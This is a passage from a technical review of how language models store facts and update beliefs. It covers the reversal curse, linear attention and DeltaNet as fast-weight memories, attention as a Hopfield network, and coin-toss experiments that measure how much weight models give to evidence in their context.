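They then trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects, using random facts so that the network couldn't exploit regularities. With 16 relations, a model that learned its token vectors memorised everything at a vector length of 128, while one with fixed random vectors needed 512. In the trained models, a linear map for each relation could read the right attribute from the subject's vector almost perfectly. Changing the part of the vector for one relation changed the answer about that relation and mostly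 left the other answers unchanged.

This form of storage makes it hard to answer questions that combine several facts, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" To answer in one pass, the model must either look up each step in a very wide MLP or hold the answers to all possible chains in the subject's vector. With ten relations and three steps, there are 1,000 chains for each subject. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that writing out the intermediate answers avoids both requirements. Once the model writes the wife's name, that name becomes a new token, and the model can read who her mother is from the token's vector. The model would then combine the two stored beliefs by activating them one at a time.

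### How to tell the two pictures apart

One way to test whether the MLP stores facts is to keep it fixed and change the subject vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues assigned new random facts to their subjects, calculated subject vectors that would encode those facts, and froze the rest of the trained network. The network recalled many of the new facts without further training. If the MLP had been a table of the old facts, it would not have contained the new ones.

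Garcia and colleagues did the opposite, keeping the token vectors fixed and swapping in an MLP that held new facts. Both experiments worked, but each used a network whose design favoured the result. Garcia and colleagues' network had frozen token vectors, so the facts had to be in the connection weights. Ravfogel and colleagues let the vectors change, and training stored facts in them.

The two pictures also predict different patterns of mistakes. In a memory where related subjects have similar keys, cross-talk might make the model give Ana's brother's city instead of hers. In the geometric picture, the model should more often read the wrong part of Ana's own vector and give, say, her occupation. Ravfogel and colleagues made their networks too small to hold all the facts and classified the errors. Between 78 and 84 per cent were correct answers to a different question about the same subject,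 compared with 0.37 per cent expected by chance. For networks with fixed vectors and similar accuracy, the figure was 39 per cent. That is still far above chance because a key that combines Ana with "city" overlaps with one that combines her with "occupation". The pattern of errors can therefore favour one picture, but a few mistakes of either kind would prove little.

Evidence from pretrained language models is consistent with the geometric picture but doesn't establish it. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on five models to predict an attribute from the activations at the last token of a subject's name. On the three models they tested with facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, the best probes ranked the right answer first 53 to 55 per cent of the time. Always guessing the most common answer would have been right 14 to 18 per cent of the time. The probes usually worked best between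 half and four-fifths of the way through the model, and less well on the token vectors at the start.

This is consistent with both accounts. An early MLP might respond to Ana's name by adding Lisbon, architect and Portuguese to her vector, as a key-value memory would, and later layers might select the one that answers the question. A probe in the middle of the model would find the same combined vector however the model produced it. To distinguish the accounts, researchers would have to change what particular MLPs add and see which answers change.

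### The reversal curse

Key-to-value storage works in only one direction, as with Ana and Lisbon, so a language model with this kind of memory might learn that A is B and still be unable to answer a question about B.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found such a failure. They fine-tuned GPT-3, which means they trained the existing model further, on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings but always in the same order. They then asked questions in both directions:

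| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% correct | 0.1% correct |
| Name, then description | 50.0% correct | 0.0% correct |

Given the description, the model was no more likely to produce the correct name than a random name from the training set. One-way storage would produce this result, because it stores nothing about the fact in the other direction. Using larger models didn't help, nor did adding extra facts stated in both orders.

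Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities and their parents. It named a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. This result is less certain because nobody outside OpenAI knew how often each order appeared in the training data, and GPT-4 may have learned to avoid questions about private individuals.

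Some questions about B are not fair tests because they have more than one correct answer. Even if Ana lives in Lisbon, she is not the only answer to "Who lives in Lisbon?" *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping A and B doesn't always produce a valid inverse. The invented descriptions in the 2023 experiment avoid this problem because each was meant to identify a single person.

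The reversal curse is evidence against symmetric storage, such as a Hopfield network's, but it is much weaker evidence for Hebbian storage in particular. A geometric memory can be just as one-sided, because Ana's vector could contain Lisbon without Lisbon's vector containing Ana. Next-token training would also produce an asymmetry in most kinds of memory, because it trains the model to predict B from A and never A from B. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) attributes part of the problem to this training objective.

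#### Can different training remove it?

The reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) explain that most things are mentioned only rarely, so a fact about them may never appear in both orders. To fix this, they train on every text a second time in reverse word order, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact.

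In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) reduced the reversal curse without training on reversed facts. They added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. A pretrained model with a billion parameters then answered up to 50 per cent of reverse questions, compared with almost none when it trained only on the forward facts.

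Their explanation concerns which solution gradient descent prefers when several would fit the data. In their one-layer model, training favours the matrix with the smallest sum of singular values, which tends to be one built from few independent patterns. A reduced example has one couple, Alice and Bob, and a matrix with rows for answers and columns for cues:

| | Cue: Alice | Cue: Bob |
|---|---|---|
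| Answer: Alice | a | x |
| Answer: Bob | 1 | b |

The forward fact, that Alice's husband is Bob, requires the 1 in the matrix. If the network learns only that fact, the sum of the singular values is smallest when a, b and x are zero, so the cue "Bob" retrieves nothing. The identity sentences make a and b equal to 1. The sum is then about 2.24 if x = 0, but only 2 if x = 1, because both columns are the same. Training therefore produces the reverse fact, although no example contained it.

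The full proof relies on some strong assumptions, including that the vectors for "husband" and "wife" are exact opposites. But it shows that a simple matrix of associations can store a fact in both directions, and that training can produce the second direction even when the training data doesn't state the fact that way. The reversal curse is therefore better evidence of what a network learns from ordinary training than of what kind of memory it has.

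Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested training methods that hide some words and make the model fill them in. One was the standard method for BERT, an older type of language model that can use the words on both sides of a gap. The other gave Gemma-3, which reads only from left to right, a copy of each sentence with gaps, followed by the complete sentence to predict. For the simplest dataset, they trained small models of both types from scratch. Those models saw 19,800 facts in both directions and 200 in only one, and the test was to reverse the 200. Despite so much evidence that the relations were reversible, ordinary next-token training scored close to zero. The masking methods did much better:

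| Dataset | BERT-style masking | Next-token training with gaps | Either method, if A is never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of invented things | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column shows that the models could reverse a fact only if training had sometimes required them to predict A. The identity sentences also require this, but the model predicts A from A itself instead of from B, so a model may not always need practice predicting A from B.

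Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the hidden activations for the two directions of each fact. If the model had a single representation of the fact, these should have been unusually close. They were far apart, and a linear probe could not reliably distinguish the shift in activations between a fact and its reverse from the shift between a fact and certain other facts. The models seemed to have learned each direction separately. A nonlinear link between the two is still possible, since the tests could detect only linear ones.

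#### The same fact in a prompt

Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 had no difficulty inferring "B is A" when "A is B" appeared in its prompt. The failure therefore comes from how models store or retrieve the fact, not from an inability to draw the inference.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, more systematically compared giving models new information in the prompt with teaching it through fine-tuning. They built datasets of information that could not have appeared in the models' pretraining data. One dataset contains invented comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and Coda-Forno and colleagues used it for the second row of their table. Models often generalised surprisingly narrowly from fine-tuning, and in some cases they generalised better from the prompt.

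By the functional standard, a fact in the prompt can therefore be closer to a belief than the same fact in the connection weights. Someone who believes that Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* can say both who composed it and what Hawthorne composed. A fine-tuned model that can answer only one of these questions has learned to respond to a particular kind of cue.

Lampinen and colleagues had a model make inferences in context, then added them to the fine-tuning data, which improved generalisation. A model that reads "A is B" and concludes "B is A" can then train on both statements. The method uses the model's existing ability to make such inferences, but it may work by storing "B is A" as another association, leaving the original as one-sided as before.

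## Does attention work like a Hebbian memory?

A language model can often use a fact from its prompt more flexibly than one it learned by fine-tuning, and it uses attention to retrieve the fact from the prompt. A simplified form of attention is exactly a Hebbian memory. Standard attention is a different kind of associative memory, and several recent models combine the two.

### Linear attention

At each token, three trained matrices turn the token's vector into a query q, a key k and a value v. Standard attention takes the dot product of q with every key so far and passes the results through softmax, a function that turns them into positive shares adding up to 1, with most going to the largest. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its share. Linear attention leaves out softmax and uses the dot products themselves:

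y = Σ v_i (k_i·q) = (Σ v_i·k_iᵀ)·q

The last bracket doesn't depend on the query, so the model can build it up while reading and discard the separate keys and values. If S is the sum so far, each token requires one write and one read:

S ← S + v·kᵀ

y = S·q

Irie and Gershman (2025) point out in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* that this is Kohonen's memory of 1972. The matrix S acts as a layer of connection weights, called fast weights, that start at zero for each new text and change at every token. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in the early 1990s that one network could learn to write the fast weights of another. In linear attention, the "slow" weights are the three trained matrices, which stay fixed during reading and determine what the model writes to S.

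Linear attention therefore has Hebbian storage. It is less clear whether it also follows the Hebbian learning rule, because the fast connections produce S·q, while the update uses v, which comes from a trained matrix. This resembles Kohonen's arrangement, in which something outside the memory supplies the right output. The key and value come from the same token, so before the memory can store Ana's city, an earlier part of the network must have brought information about Ana into the vector for "Lisbon".

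Suppose a prompt says that Ana lives in Lisbon, that her brother lives in Madrid and that Ana has since moved to Rome. With the keys from the earlier example, linear attention makes the same updates as Hebb's rule, so Lisbon and Rome again end up tied. Storing every key and value separately wouldn't break the tie, because without softmax they give the same output as S.

### Correcting the state

DeltaNet, a later version of linear attention, uses the delta rule to write:

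S ← S + β(v − S·k)·kᵀ

The model calculates the writing strength β for each token. Setting β = 1 gives the earlier write, which moved Ana to Rome and left her brother's answer a margin of only 0.04. At β = 0.8, Ana's reading is (0.2, 0.12, 0.8) and her brother's is (0.12, 0.71, 0.48), so both answers are right, by margins of 0.6 and 0.23.

According to Irie and Gershman, DeltaNet has consistently outperformed the purely additive version in language modelling and several other tasks. A version using Oja's rule did worse than DeltaNet on some tasks, which makes sense because Oja's rule doesn't correct errors.

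The delta rule can also track a state that alternates. Suppose a text mentions several times that someone flipped a light switch. If β can be as high as 2, the model can use β = 2 and write a value of zero at each mention, which turns S·k into −S·k (for a key of length 1). The sign then records whether the light is on. Models that only add new associations and let old ones decay fail at this kind of task.

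Gated DeltaNet adds decay to the delta rule. *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) gives its update as

S ← α·S·(I − β·k·kᵀ) + β·v·kᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the old state that survives. The model calculates α for each token too. In this version β stays below 1, which rules out the sign flip. As before, decay can damage facts that are still true. In the example, with β almost 1 and α = 0.9, the brother's reading gives Madrid about 0.58 and Rome 0.6, so the memory wrongly places him in Rome.

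Kimi Delta Attention gives each dimension of the key its own decay rate. If only the first dimension decayed in the example, Madrid would stay at 0.64 and the brother's answer would still be correct. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) notes that a single number still controls the strength of the correction. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026), from NVIDIA, uses separate controls for erasing and writing.

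None of these rules records how much evidence supports an association. Bonnet, Lohoff and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember, Learn, and Forget in Attention-Based Models*, add something like this record by treating each fast weight as an estimate with some uncertainty. Each write makes the connections it uses more certain, and the more certain a connection is, the less later writes change it. Certainty also fades over time, because otherwise the memory would eventually stop changing in response to new evidence. In models with 760 million parameters, predictions on long texts got worse much more slowly with this change.

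### Language models with fast weights

Several current language models use fast weights in most of their attention layers and softmax attention in the rest:

| Model | Fast-weight layers | Softmax attention layers | How the fast weights change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24 | 8 | Gated DeltaNet |
| Kimi K3 | 69 | 24 | Kimi Delta Attention |
| Granite 4.0-H | 36 | 4 | Mamba-2 (addition with decay) |

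The Qwen figures come from *dQwen3.5* (2026). The technical report *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a later design that also combines Gated DeltaNet with standard attention. This design did better than a standard transformer on eight of nine benchmarks, but according to the report, the comparison doesn't show which component caused the improvement.

K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, is built partly on Kimi Delta Attention (Kimi, 2026), and SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* gives its layer counts from the model's published files. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, keeps all 69 fast-weight layers. Another model's developers chose the same mechanism after tests on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters. Replacing Gated DeltaNet with Kimi Delta Attention raised those models' mathematics scores by about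 2 to 6 percentage points, according to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026).

A model that uses fast weights in most of its layers may not recall most facts from them. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, gave Qwen3.5 and Granite models a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. When they cut Qwen3.5-9B off after successive layers, its answers stayed at chance until the remaining layers included a particular softmax layer.

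The fast-weight layers were still essential. Removing the first fast-weight block reduced accuracy to 1 per cent, because that block preserves information about which token is which. The block just before the important softmax layer helped to form that layer's query. Zeng and colleagues copied this block's output at the last token from a prompt for one key's value into a prompt for another's. The model then gave the first key's value in 99 per cent of cases.

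In this task, the fast weights carried the question and softmax attention retrieved the answer. Softmax attention can easily search a list of eight pairs of single tokens, so fast weights may contribute more to recall in long, less orderly texts. The result fits Irie and Gershman's observation that standard transformers are much better than fast-weight models at precise retrieval.

### Standard attention and the modern Hopfield network

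Standard attention keeps every key and value, so its memory grows with the text. When the model reads from this memory, softmax picks out the best match. If the model multiplies the dot products by 10 before applying softmax, then before Ana's move, her query gives Lisbon a share of 0.98 and Madrid 0.02, compared with readings of 1 and 0.6 from the linear memory.

Softmax doesn't by itself determine which of two conflicting facts is current. If the keys for Ana's old and new cities are identical, Lisbon and Rome receive equal weight. But the keys can also reflect position and surrounding words, such as "has moved", so a query can give Rome more weight even though both entries are still stored. Linear attention with the delta rule removes the old answer when it writes the new one, whereas standard attention has to resolve the conflict each time it reads.

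In 2020, Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues found that standard attention matches one update of a modern Hopfield network. This type of network stores patterns x_i that can take any values, and its state ξ has the energy

E(ξ) = ½ ξ·ξ − (1/λ) log Σ exp(λ x_i·ξ)

where λ sets how sharply it distinguishes between patterns. The gradient of this energy is ξ − Σ p_i·x_i, where the p_i are the softmax shares for the scores λ x_i·ξ. Taking one full step downhill gives

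ξ ← Σ p_i·x_i

Attention calculates these same shares if the starting state is treated as the query and the stored patterns as the keys. It then uses them to combine the values instead of the keys.

Attention still differs from Hopfield's 1982 network in two ways. Each pattern has its own term in the energy, so the patterns don't have to be added together in a single matrix of connection weights. Attention also takes only one step, while Hopfield's network continues until it settles.

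*In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (Smart, Bietti and Sengupta, 2025) shows why taking one step can be better than settling into a stable state. Each prompt contained clean samples from some distribution and one noisy sample, which the model had to restore. The clean samples lay in a flat subspace, on a sphere or in clusters. A single trained attention layer came close to the best possible accuracy, and its calculation amounted to one step down an energy landscape defined by the prompt.

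Attention can give a useful estimate that matches none of its stored values. For example, suppose clean values are +1 or −1 equally often, the noise has a variance of 1 and the noisy value is 0.5. With λ = 1, one step gives an estimate of about 0.46, which has the smallest expected squared error, about 0.79. Choosing the nearer stored value, +1, has an expected error of 1.08, because the true value is −1 about 27 per cent of the time. Letting the network settle moves the estimate to 0, a spurious state between the two stored values, with an error of 1.

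Wu, Hsiao and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning as Conditioned Associative Memory Retrieval*, use the same connection to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. They describe the examples as reshaping the energy landscape. In the formula above, each new pattern adds a term to the energy and can move its valleys. Hebb's rule also reshapes a landscape, but by changing connection weights. Both analyses use one-layer attention and simple mathematical tasks, so neither establishes that large language models learn from their prompts this way.

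### A prompt as a change to the MLP

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) ask how to change the weights of the feed-forward layer (MLP) so that the output stays the same when part of the prompt is removed.

Let a be attention's output for some token without that part of the prompt, and a + d its output with it. If W is the MLP's first matrix of connection weights, the full prompt produces W·(a + d). In the version without residual connections, the shorter prompt produces the same result if W changes by

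ΔW = (W·d)·aᵀ / |a|²

because ΔW·a = W·d. This is a rank-one change, meaning a single outer product. It's also the smallest change that works, measured by the sum of its squared elements. For example, let W have rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), with a = (1, 0) and d = (0, 1). Then ΔW has rows (1, 0) and (3, 0). The original matrix turns (1, 1) into (3, 3), and the changed matrix turns (1, 0) into (3, 3).

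The formula is a delta-rule write in which a is the key and W·(a + d) is the target, but the model never performs this write. Dherin and colleagues call the update "implicit" because it belongs to a different calculation that would give the same output. Deleting the prompt's stored keys and values after the model had read the prompt would erase the information in them, whereas a real change to the MLP would remain.

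Each token also needs its own update. In the example, ΔW has no effect on another token whose attention output is (0, 1), even if the prompt would have changed that token's output too. A real change to the connection weights would have to work for every question about the fact at once.

The equivalence holds for any prompt and even for untrained networks, so it can't by itself explain why a trained model learns well from examples. Dherin and colleagues also describe the updates for successive tokens as steps of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that any series of additions can be written that way. They show that, with linear attention and specially chosen connection weights, the updates amount to one step of gradient descent on the squared error of the examples. This proves that a transformer could learn this way, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces one that does.

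In their experiments on small transformers trained to infer linear functions from examples, the implicit updates reduced the error in much the same way as real fine-tuning on those examples, and pointed in similar directions. They also calculated a single fixed change for each prompt by averaging over up to 100 questions. In a one-layer model, this change worked better on new questions as the average included more questions. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the theory to more realistic transformer blocks, but also tested it only on simple linear tasks. It is still an open question how well one fixed change could replace an ordinary text prompt.

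### Adding Hebbian learning to a transformer

Some researchers have given the MLP connection weights that really do change during reading. Chaudhary (2025), in *Enabling Robust In-Context Memory and Rapid Task Adaptation in Transformers*, added fast weights w to the MLPs of small transformers, using the rule

w ← (1 − η)w + η·α∘(p·qᵀ)

Here p is the layer's input, q is its output, α gives each connection its own learning rate, and ∘ multiplies the two matrices element by element. The model calculates η at each step to control when it learns. Unlike linear attention, this rule uses the layer's actual output, so it is Hebbian in the learning sense. A second version updated the fast weights using the gradient of an error that the model generated itself.

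| Task | Hebbian | Gradient-based | No fast weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling a sequence after a delay | 72.7% | 74.5% | 72.1% |
| Learning which rewards go with which cues (error) | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.053 |
| Classifying photographs after one example of each class | 31.9% | 27.4% | 28.9% |
| Classifying handwritten characters in the same way | 23.7% | 20.1% | 19.2% |
| Inferring a function from ten examples (error) | 1.55 | 1.59 | 2.00 |

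Fast weights helped most clearly on the last task, where both kinds reduced the error by more than a fifth. The Hebbian version did best at classification, but its result for handwritten characters was only slightly better than the 20 per cent expected from guessing among five classes. The Hebbian version made almost no difference to sequence recall, and the model without fast weights did best on the task with cues and rewards.

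Each figure averages only three runs of a two-layer model. In earlier work by Yu Duan and colleagues, a recurrent network without fast weights scored 39.9 per cent on the photographs, and one with Hebbian learning scored 55.5 per cent. Chaudhary's transformers therefore learned this task poorly, and these experiments can't establish whether Hebbian learning would help a large, well-trained language model.

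### Synapses and lasting memories

Irie and Gershman suggest that a brain might implement fast weights using two types of receptor that detect the same chemical signal at a synapse. AMPA receptors carry most of the fast signal between neurons, and their effect can strengthen within seconds, so they could act as the fast weights. NMDA receptors, whose strength usually changes more slowly, let calcium into the receiving neuron, and the calcium level could act as the value to be stored. Recent activity might implement the delta rule by setting a calcium threshold below which a synapse would weaken instead of strengthening.

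They call this proposal speculative. It shows that known processes could support a similar rule, but not that synapses use it to store facts. Another difficulty is that backpropagation learns the matrices that produce a model's keys and values. During training, errors in later predictions can change these matrices so that the keys for Ana and her brother overlap less. Hebb's rule has no comparable way to improve the patterns it stores.

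Irie and Gershman suggest comparing training slow weights to the evolution of the ability to learn, and changes in fast weights to learning within a lifetime. This comparison works for a system that learns only how to remember during training. It works less well for language models, because they also learn facts about particular people and places during training, and humans have to learn such facts within their lifetimes.

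Humans can form lasting memories from what they read, but when a conversation with a standard transformer ends, its keys and values don't affect later conversations unless another system saves them. The fast weights in linear attention also start each conversation at zero. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form new long-term ones. In the paper's terms, attention adapts at every token and a trained MLP never does, so a transformer has only the two extreme speeds of learning.

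Their alternative, HOPE, replaces the usual MLP with a series of memories that update at different rates. Fast memories adapt to recent material, and slower ones keep what they learn for longer, so the model can recover some knowledge that the fast memories have lost. The idea resembles McClelland and colleagues' theory of fast learning in the hippocampus and slow learning in the neocortex, but with a range of speeds instead of two. Behrouz and colleagues report promising results in learning new languages and answering questions about new texts.

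They also argue that backpropagation itself trains an associative memory that maps each layer's inputs to its errors. This fits the outer-product form of the gradient, but they use "associative memory" so broadly that almost any trained network contains one, including networks that never learn by Hebb's rule.

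## How well do language models revise beliefs on evidence in their context?

Activations and fast weights can hold a fact from the prompt for as long as a conversation lasts. But a belief should also change by the right amount when new evidence arrives. A coin with an unknown bias is a good test of this, because probability theory specifies what an observer should predict and how much each toss should change that prediction.

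### The coin standard

Suppose an observer starts by treating every possible rate of heads as equally likely. After k heads in n tosses, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, gives the probability of heads on the next toss as

p = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

After one head in two tosses, the predicted probability of heads is 0.5, and it is the same after twenty heads in forty. If the next toss comes up heads, the first prediction rises to 0.6 and the second only to about 0.51. The predictions differ in evidence weight, the number of new observations a prediction is worth. For an ideal observer who has seen k heads in n tosses, the evidence weight is n. After m more tosses with j heads, the observer's prediction becomes (k + j + 1)/(n + m + 2), so the old evidence counts against the new in the ratio n to m.

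Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, listed coin tosses in a prompt and measured the probability that the next word was "heads". Every model favoured heads when the prompt contained no tosses. Models without instruction training mostly still gave heads 60 to 80 per cent when the prompt stated a different bias. Listing tosses changed the predictions much more than stating the bias did, and roughly as Bayes' rule requires, except that older tosses counted for less. Gupta and colleagues modelled this by multiplying the earlier counts by a discount factor slightly below 1 before adding each new toss. With a factor of 0.95, for example, the total weight of the tosses could never exceed 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. Discounting older tosses is a mistake if the bias is fixed, but sensible if it might change, as it did halfway through their test.

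*BayesBench* (2026) gave models the result of one coin toss in each turn of a conversation. Smaller models' probability estimates often stayed too close to 0.5, while those of larger models often moved too far towards 0 or 1.

### Belief states in the residual stream

These tests examine only the model's output. Other research looks in the activations for the probabilities an ideal observer would hold. It uses hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit tokens with probabilities that depend on the state. An observer who sees only the tokens can't know the current state but can assign a probability to each possible state. These probabilities form the observer's belief state.

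One such process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. In one version, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.15. The state it arrives in emits its own token with probability 0.6 and each of the other two with probability 0.2. The observer begins with a third on each state, and a first token of A changes this to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The second token requires two steps:

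1. The state may have changed since the first token, which makes the probabilities (0.48, 0.26, 0.26).
2. The observer multiplies each by the chance that the state would emit the new token, then rescales them to add up to 1. A second A gives about (0.73, 0.13, 0.13), and a B gives (0.32, 0.51, 0.17).

Three probabilities that add up to 1 define a point in a triangle. The points that an observer of Mess3 can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to predict the next token of this process. They then fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional residual stream to the correct belief states, and the mapped points formed the fractal. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input and fitted the map again, it sent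 every point to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting alone had not created the pattern.

In Mess3, the next-token probabilities determine the belief state, so the network might have represented only those probabilities. Shai and colleagues therefore tried a process that emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which predict the next token identically. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but poorly matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The network therefore represented distinctions that matter only for later tokens, though it spread them over several layers.

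#### A recurrent update without recurrence

Each belief state depends on the one before it, but attention processes the whole sequence in parallel. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out how a one-layer transformer updates beliefs in parallel. Its attention starts from the belief an observer would hold with no evidence and adds a correction for each token, calculated as if that token were the only one.

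In the version of Mess3 above, an A raises the probability of its own state by 0.27 and lowers the other two by 0.13 each. With each further token, this correction shrinks to 55 per cent of its previous size, because the state may have changed (0.55 is 1 − 3 × 0.15). The trained network's attention to a token n places back fell roughly as 0.55ⁿ and hardly depended on what the tokens were.

After two As, adding the corrections gives 0.75 for the first state, close to the exact 0.73. After a long run of As, it gives 0.93 when the exact value is 0.82, because each A adds the same amount however confident the observer already is. The MLP then adjusts the result to be close to the exact belief states.

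If the process moves to each of the other states with probability 0.4, the factor becomes −0.2 and the correction should change sign at every step. Attention shares can't be negative, so a single attention head (one set of query, key and value matrices) should have trouble making these corrections. A transformer with one head did predict poorly on such processes, and adding a second head solved the problem.

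#### Pretrained models

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for belief states in six ordinary language models, the largest with 9 billion parameters. The models read sequences of 20,000 tokens from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them invented for the study. Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens and then levelled off. Once they had, linear probes could read the belief states from the activations, with R² values of 0.83 to 0.99 at the best layers. When the researchers changed the activations at the last ten tokens to encode a different belief state, the models' predictions shifted towards those that fitted the new state. Random belief states did not have this effect.

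This goes beyond a successful probe, because altering the activations also changed the output in the appropriate way. But the models' predictions were less impressive. Qwen3.5-9B's were typically about as accurate as those of an ideal observer who remembers only the last three to five tokens.

A belief state for Mess3 contains everything an observer needs to update on the next token. For a coin of unknown bias, the observer needs both the predicted rate of heads and how much evidence that prediction rests on. A probe that finds only the predicted rate would miss part of the belief.

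### Context and steering as two routes to one belief

Researchers can change what a model appears to believe without changing its connection weights, either by prompting it or by adding a steering vector to its activations. They usually make the vector by averaging the activations for each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that both methods change the same quantity, the odds the model gives to some hypothesis about its context. In their main experiments, the hypothesis was that the answers should come from someone with a particular personality, such as a person who thinks life has no meaning. The prompt contained up to 128 questions answered in character, and the model then answered yes or no to a new one.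 Their formula for the logarithm of the odds is

log-odds = b + c·s + γ·N^(1−α)

where b is the starting log-odds, s the strength of the steering vector and N the number of examples. The constants c, γ and α come from fitting the formula to the data. Steering works like a change in the prior, the probability before any evidence, and examples work as evidence. The two effects simply add.

For example, let b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the model starts with a probability of about 2 per cent and needs 16 examples to reach even odds, because √16 = 4. A steering vector that adds 2 to the log-odds reduces the number needed to 4. Near the crossover, a small change in the number of examples or the steering strength can change the model's behaviour abruptly.

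For Llama-3.1-8B, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's average behaviour in cases not used to fit it. The formula describes individual answers less well, and it fails when the steering is very strong. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and in at least one other model it had no clear effect. Expecting answers in character is also different from believing what the character believes.

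### Equal answers with different evidence weights

Bigelow and colleagues compare the two routes by the answers they produce. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, ask whether beliefs that produce the same answer also respond alike to new evidence. They gave nine open-weight models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, information about a coin. There were six routes, though only the first four were possible in every model they tested in full:

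| Route | What the model receives | Evidence weight for an ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Up to 64 outcomes, in order | The number of outcomes |
| Summary | The number of heads and tails | The number stated |
| Told rate | A source's report of the rate, with the source's past accuracy | Depends on the source |
| Instruction | An order to assume a certain rate | Unlimited |
| Steering | A record, with a steering vector added to its activations | Same as the record |
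| Transplant | A record of 8, with activations copied from the end of a record of 64 | 64 |

One measure of the model's belief is the continuation, the probability it gives to heads as the next item in the sequence. The other is the estimate, its answer to a question about either how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses or how probable heads is on the next one. For an ideal observer, the continuation and both answers agree.

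New tosses then followed, usually sixteen, with 25 or 75 per cent heads. If a is how strongly the final answer depends on the old proportion of heads, S how strongly it depends on the new one, and m the number of new tosses, the evidence weight is

w = m·a/S

An ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones has a = 64/82 and S = 16/82, so w = 16 × 4 = 64.

In the smaller models, even the initial belief depended on how Li and colleagues measured it. Telling Llama-3.1-8B a rate moved its estimate almost one for one but left its continuation unchanged, while showing it a record of 64 tosses changed its continuation but not its estimate. This helps explain why stated biases had so little effect in Gupta and colleagues' experiments, which measured continuations.

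Across the nine models, 64 observations were worth between 20 and 53 as a record and between 9 and 151 as a summary. These are the figures for five of them:

| Model | Record, expected heads in 100 | Summary, expected heads in 100 | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
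| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Larger models came no closer to 64, although in the three largest, a record and its summary had similar evidence weights when the question was about the next toss. The errors also differed in direction. An AI agent that replaces a long record with a summary to save space may therefore revise its beliefs too little or too much when it gets new evidence, and no single correction would work for every model.

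The layout of the text also mattered. In Llama-3.1-8B, sixteen new tosses shifted the continuation more than they should have when they were on their own line, but did not shift it at all when they came at the end of the old record's line.

#### Writing out the counts

The differences nearly vanished when three of the models could reason before answering. They then gave both a record and a summary of 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses. The models almost always wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated a proportion from the total.

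The models' weak point was counting a long record. In one case, Qwen3-32B counted 26 heads where there were 27 and answered 41 per cent instead of 42. When Qwen3.8-27B miscounted in a way that affected the answer, its answer followed the written count in 179 of 183 cases, so its belief was then based on the text it had written rather than on the original record.

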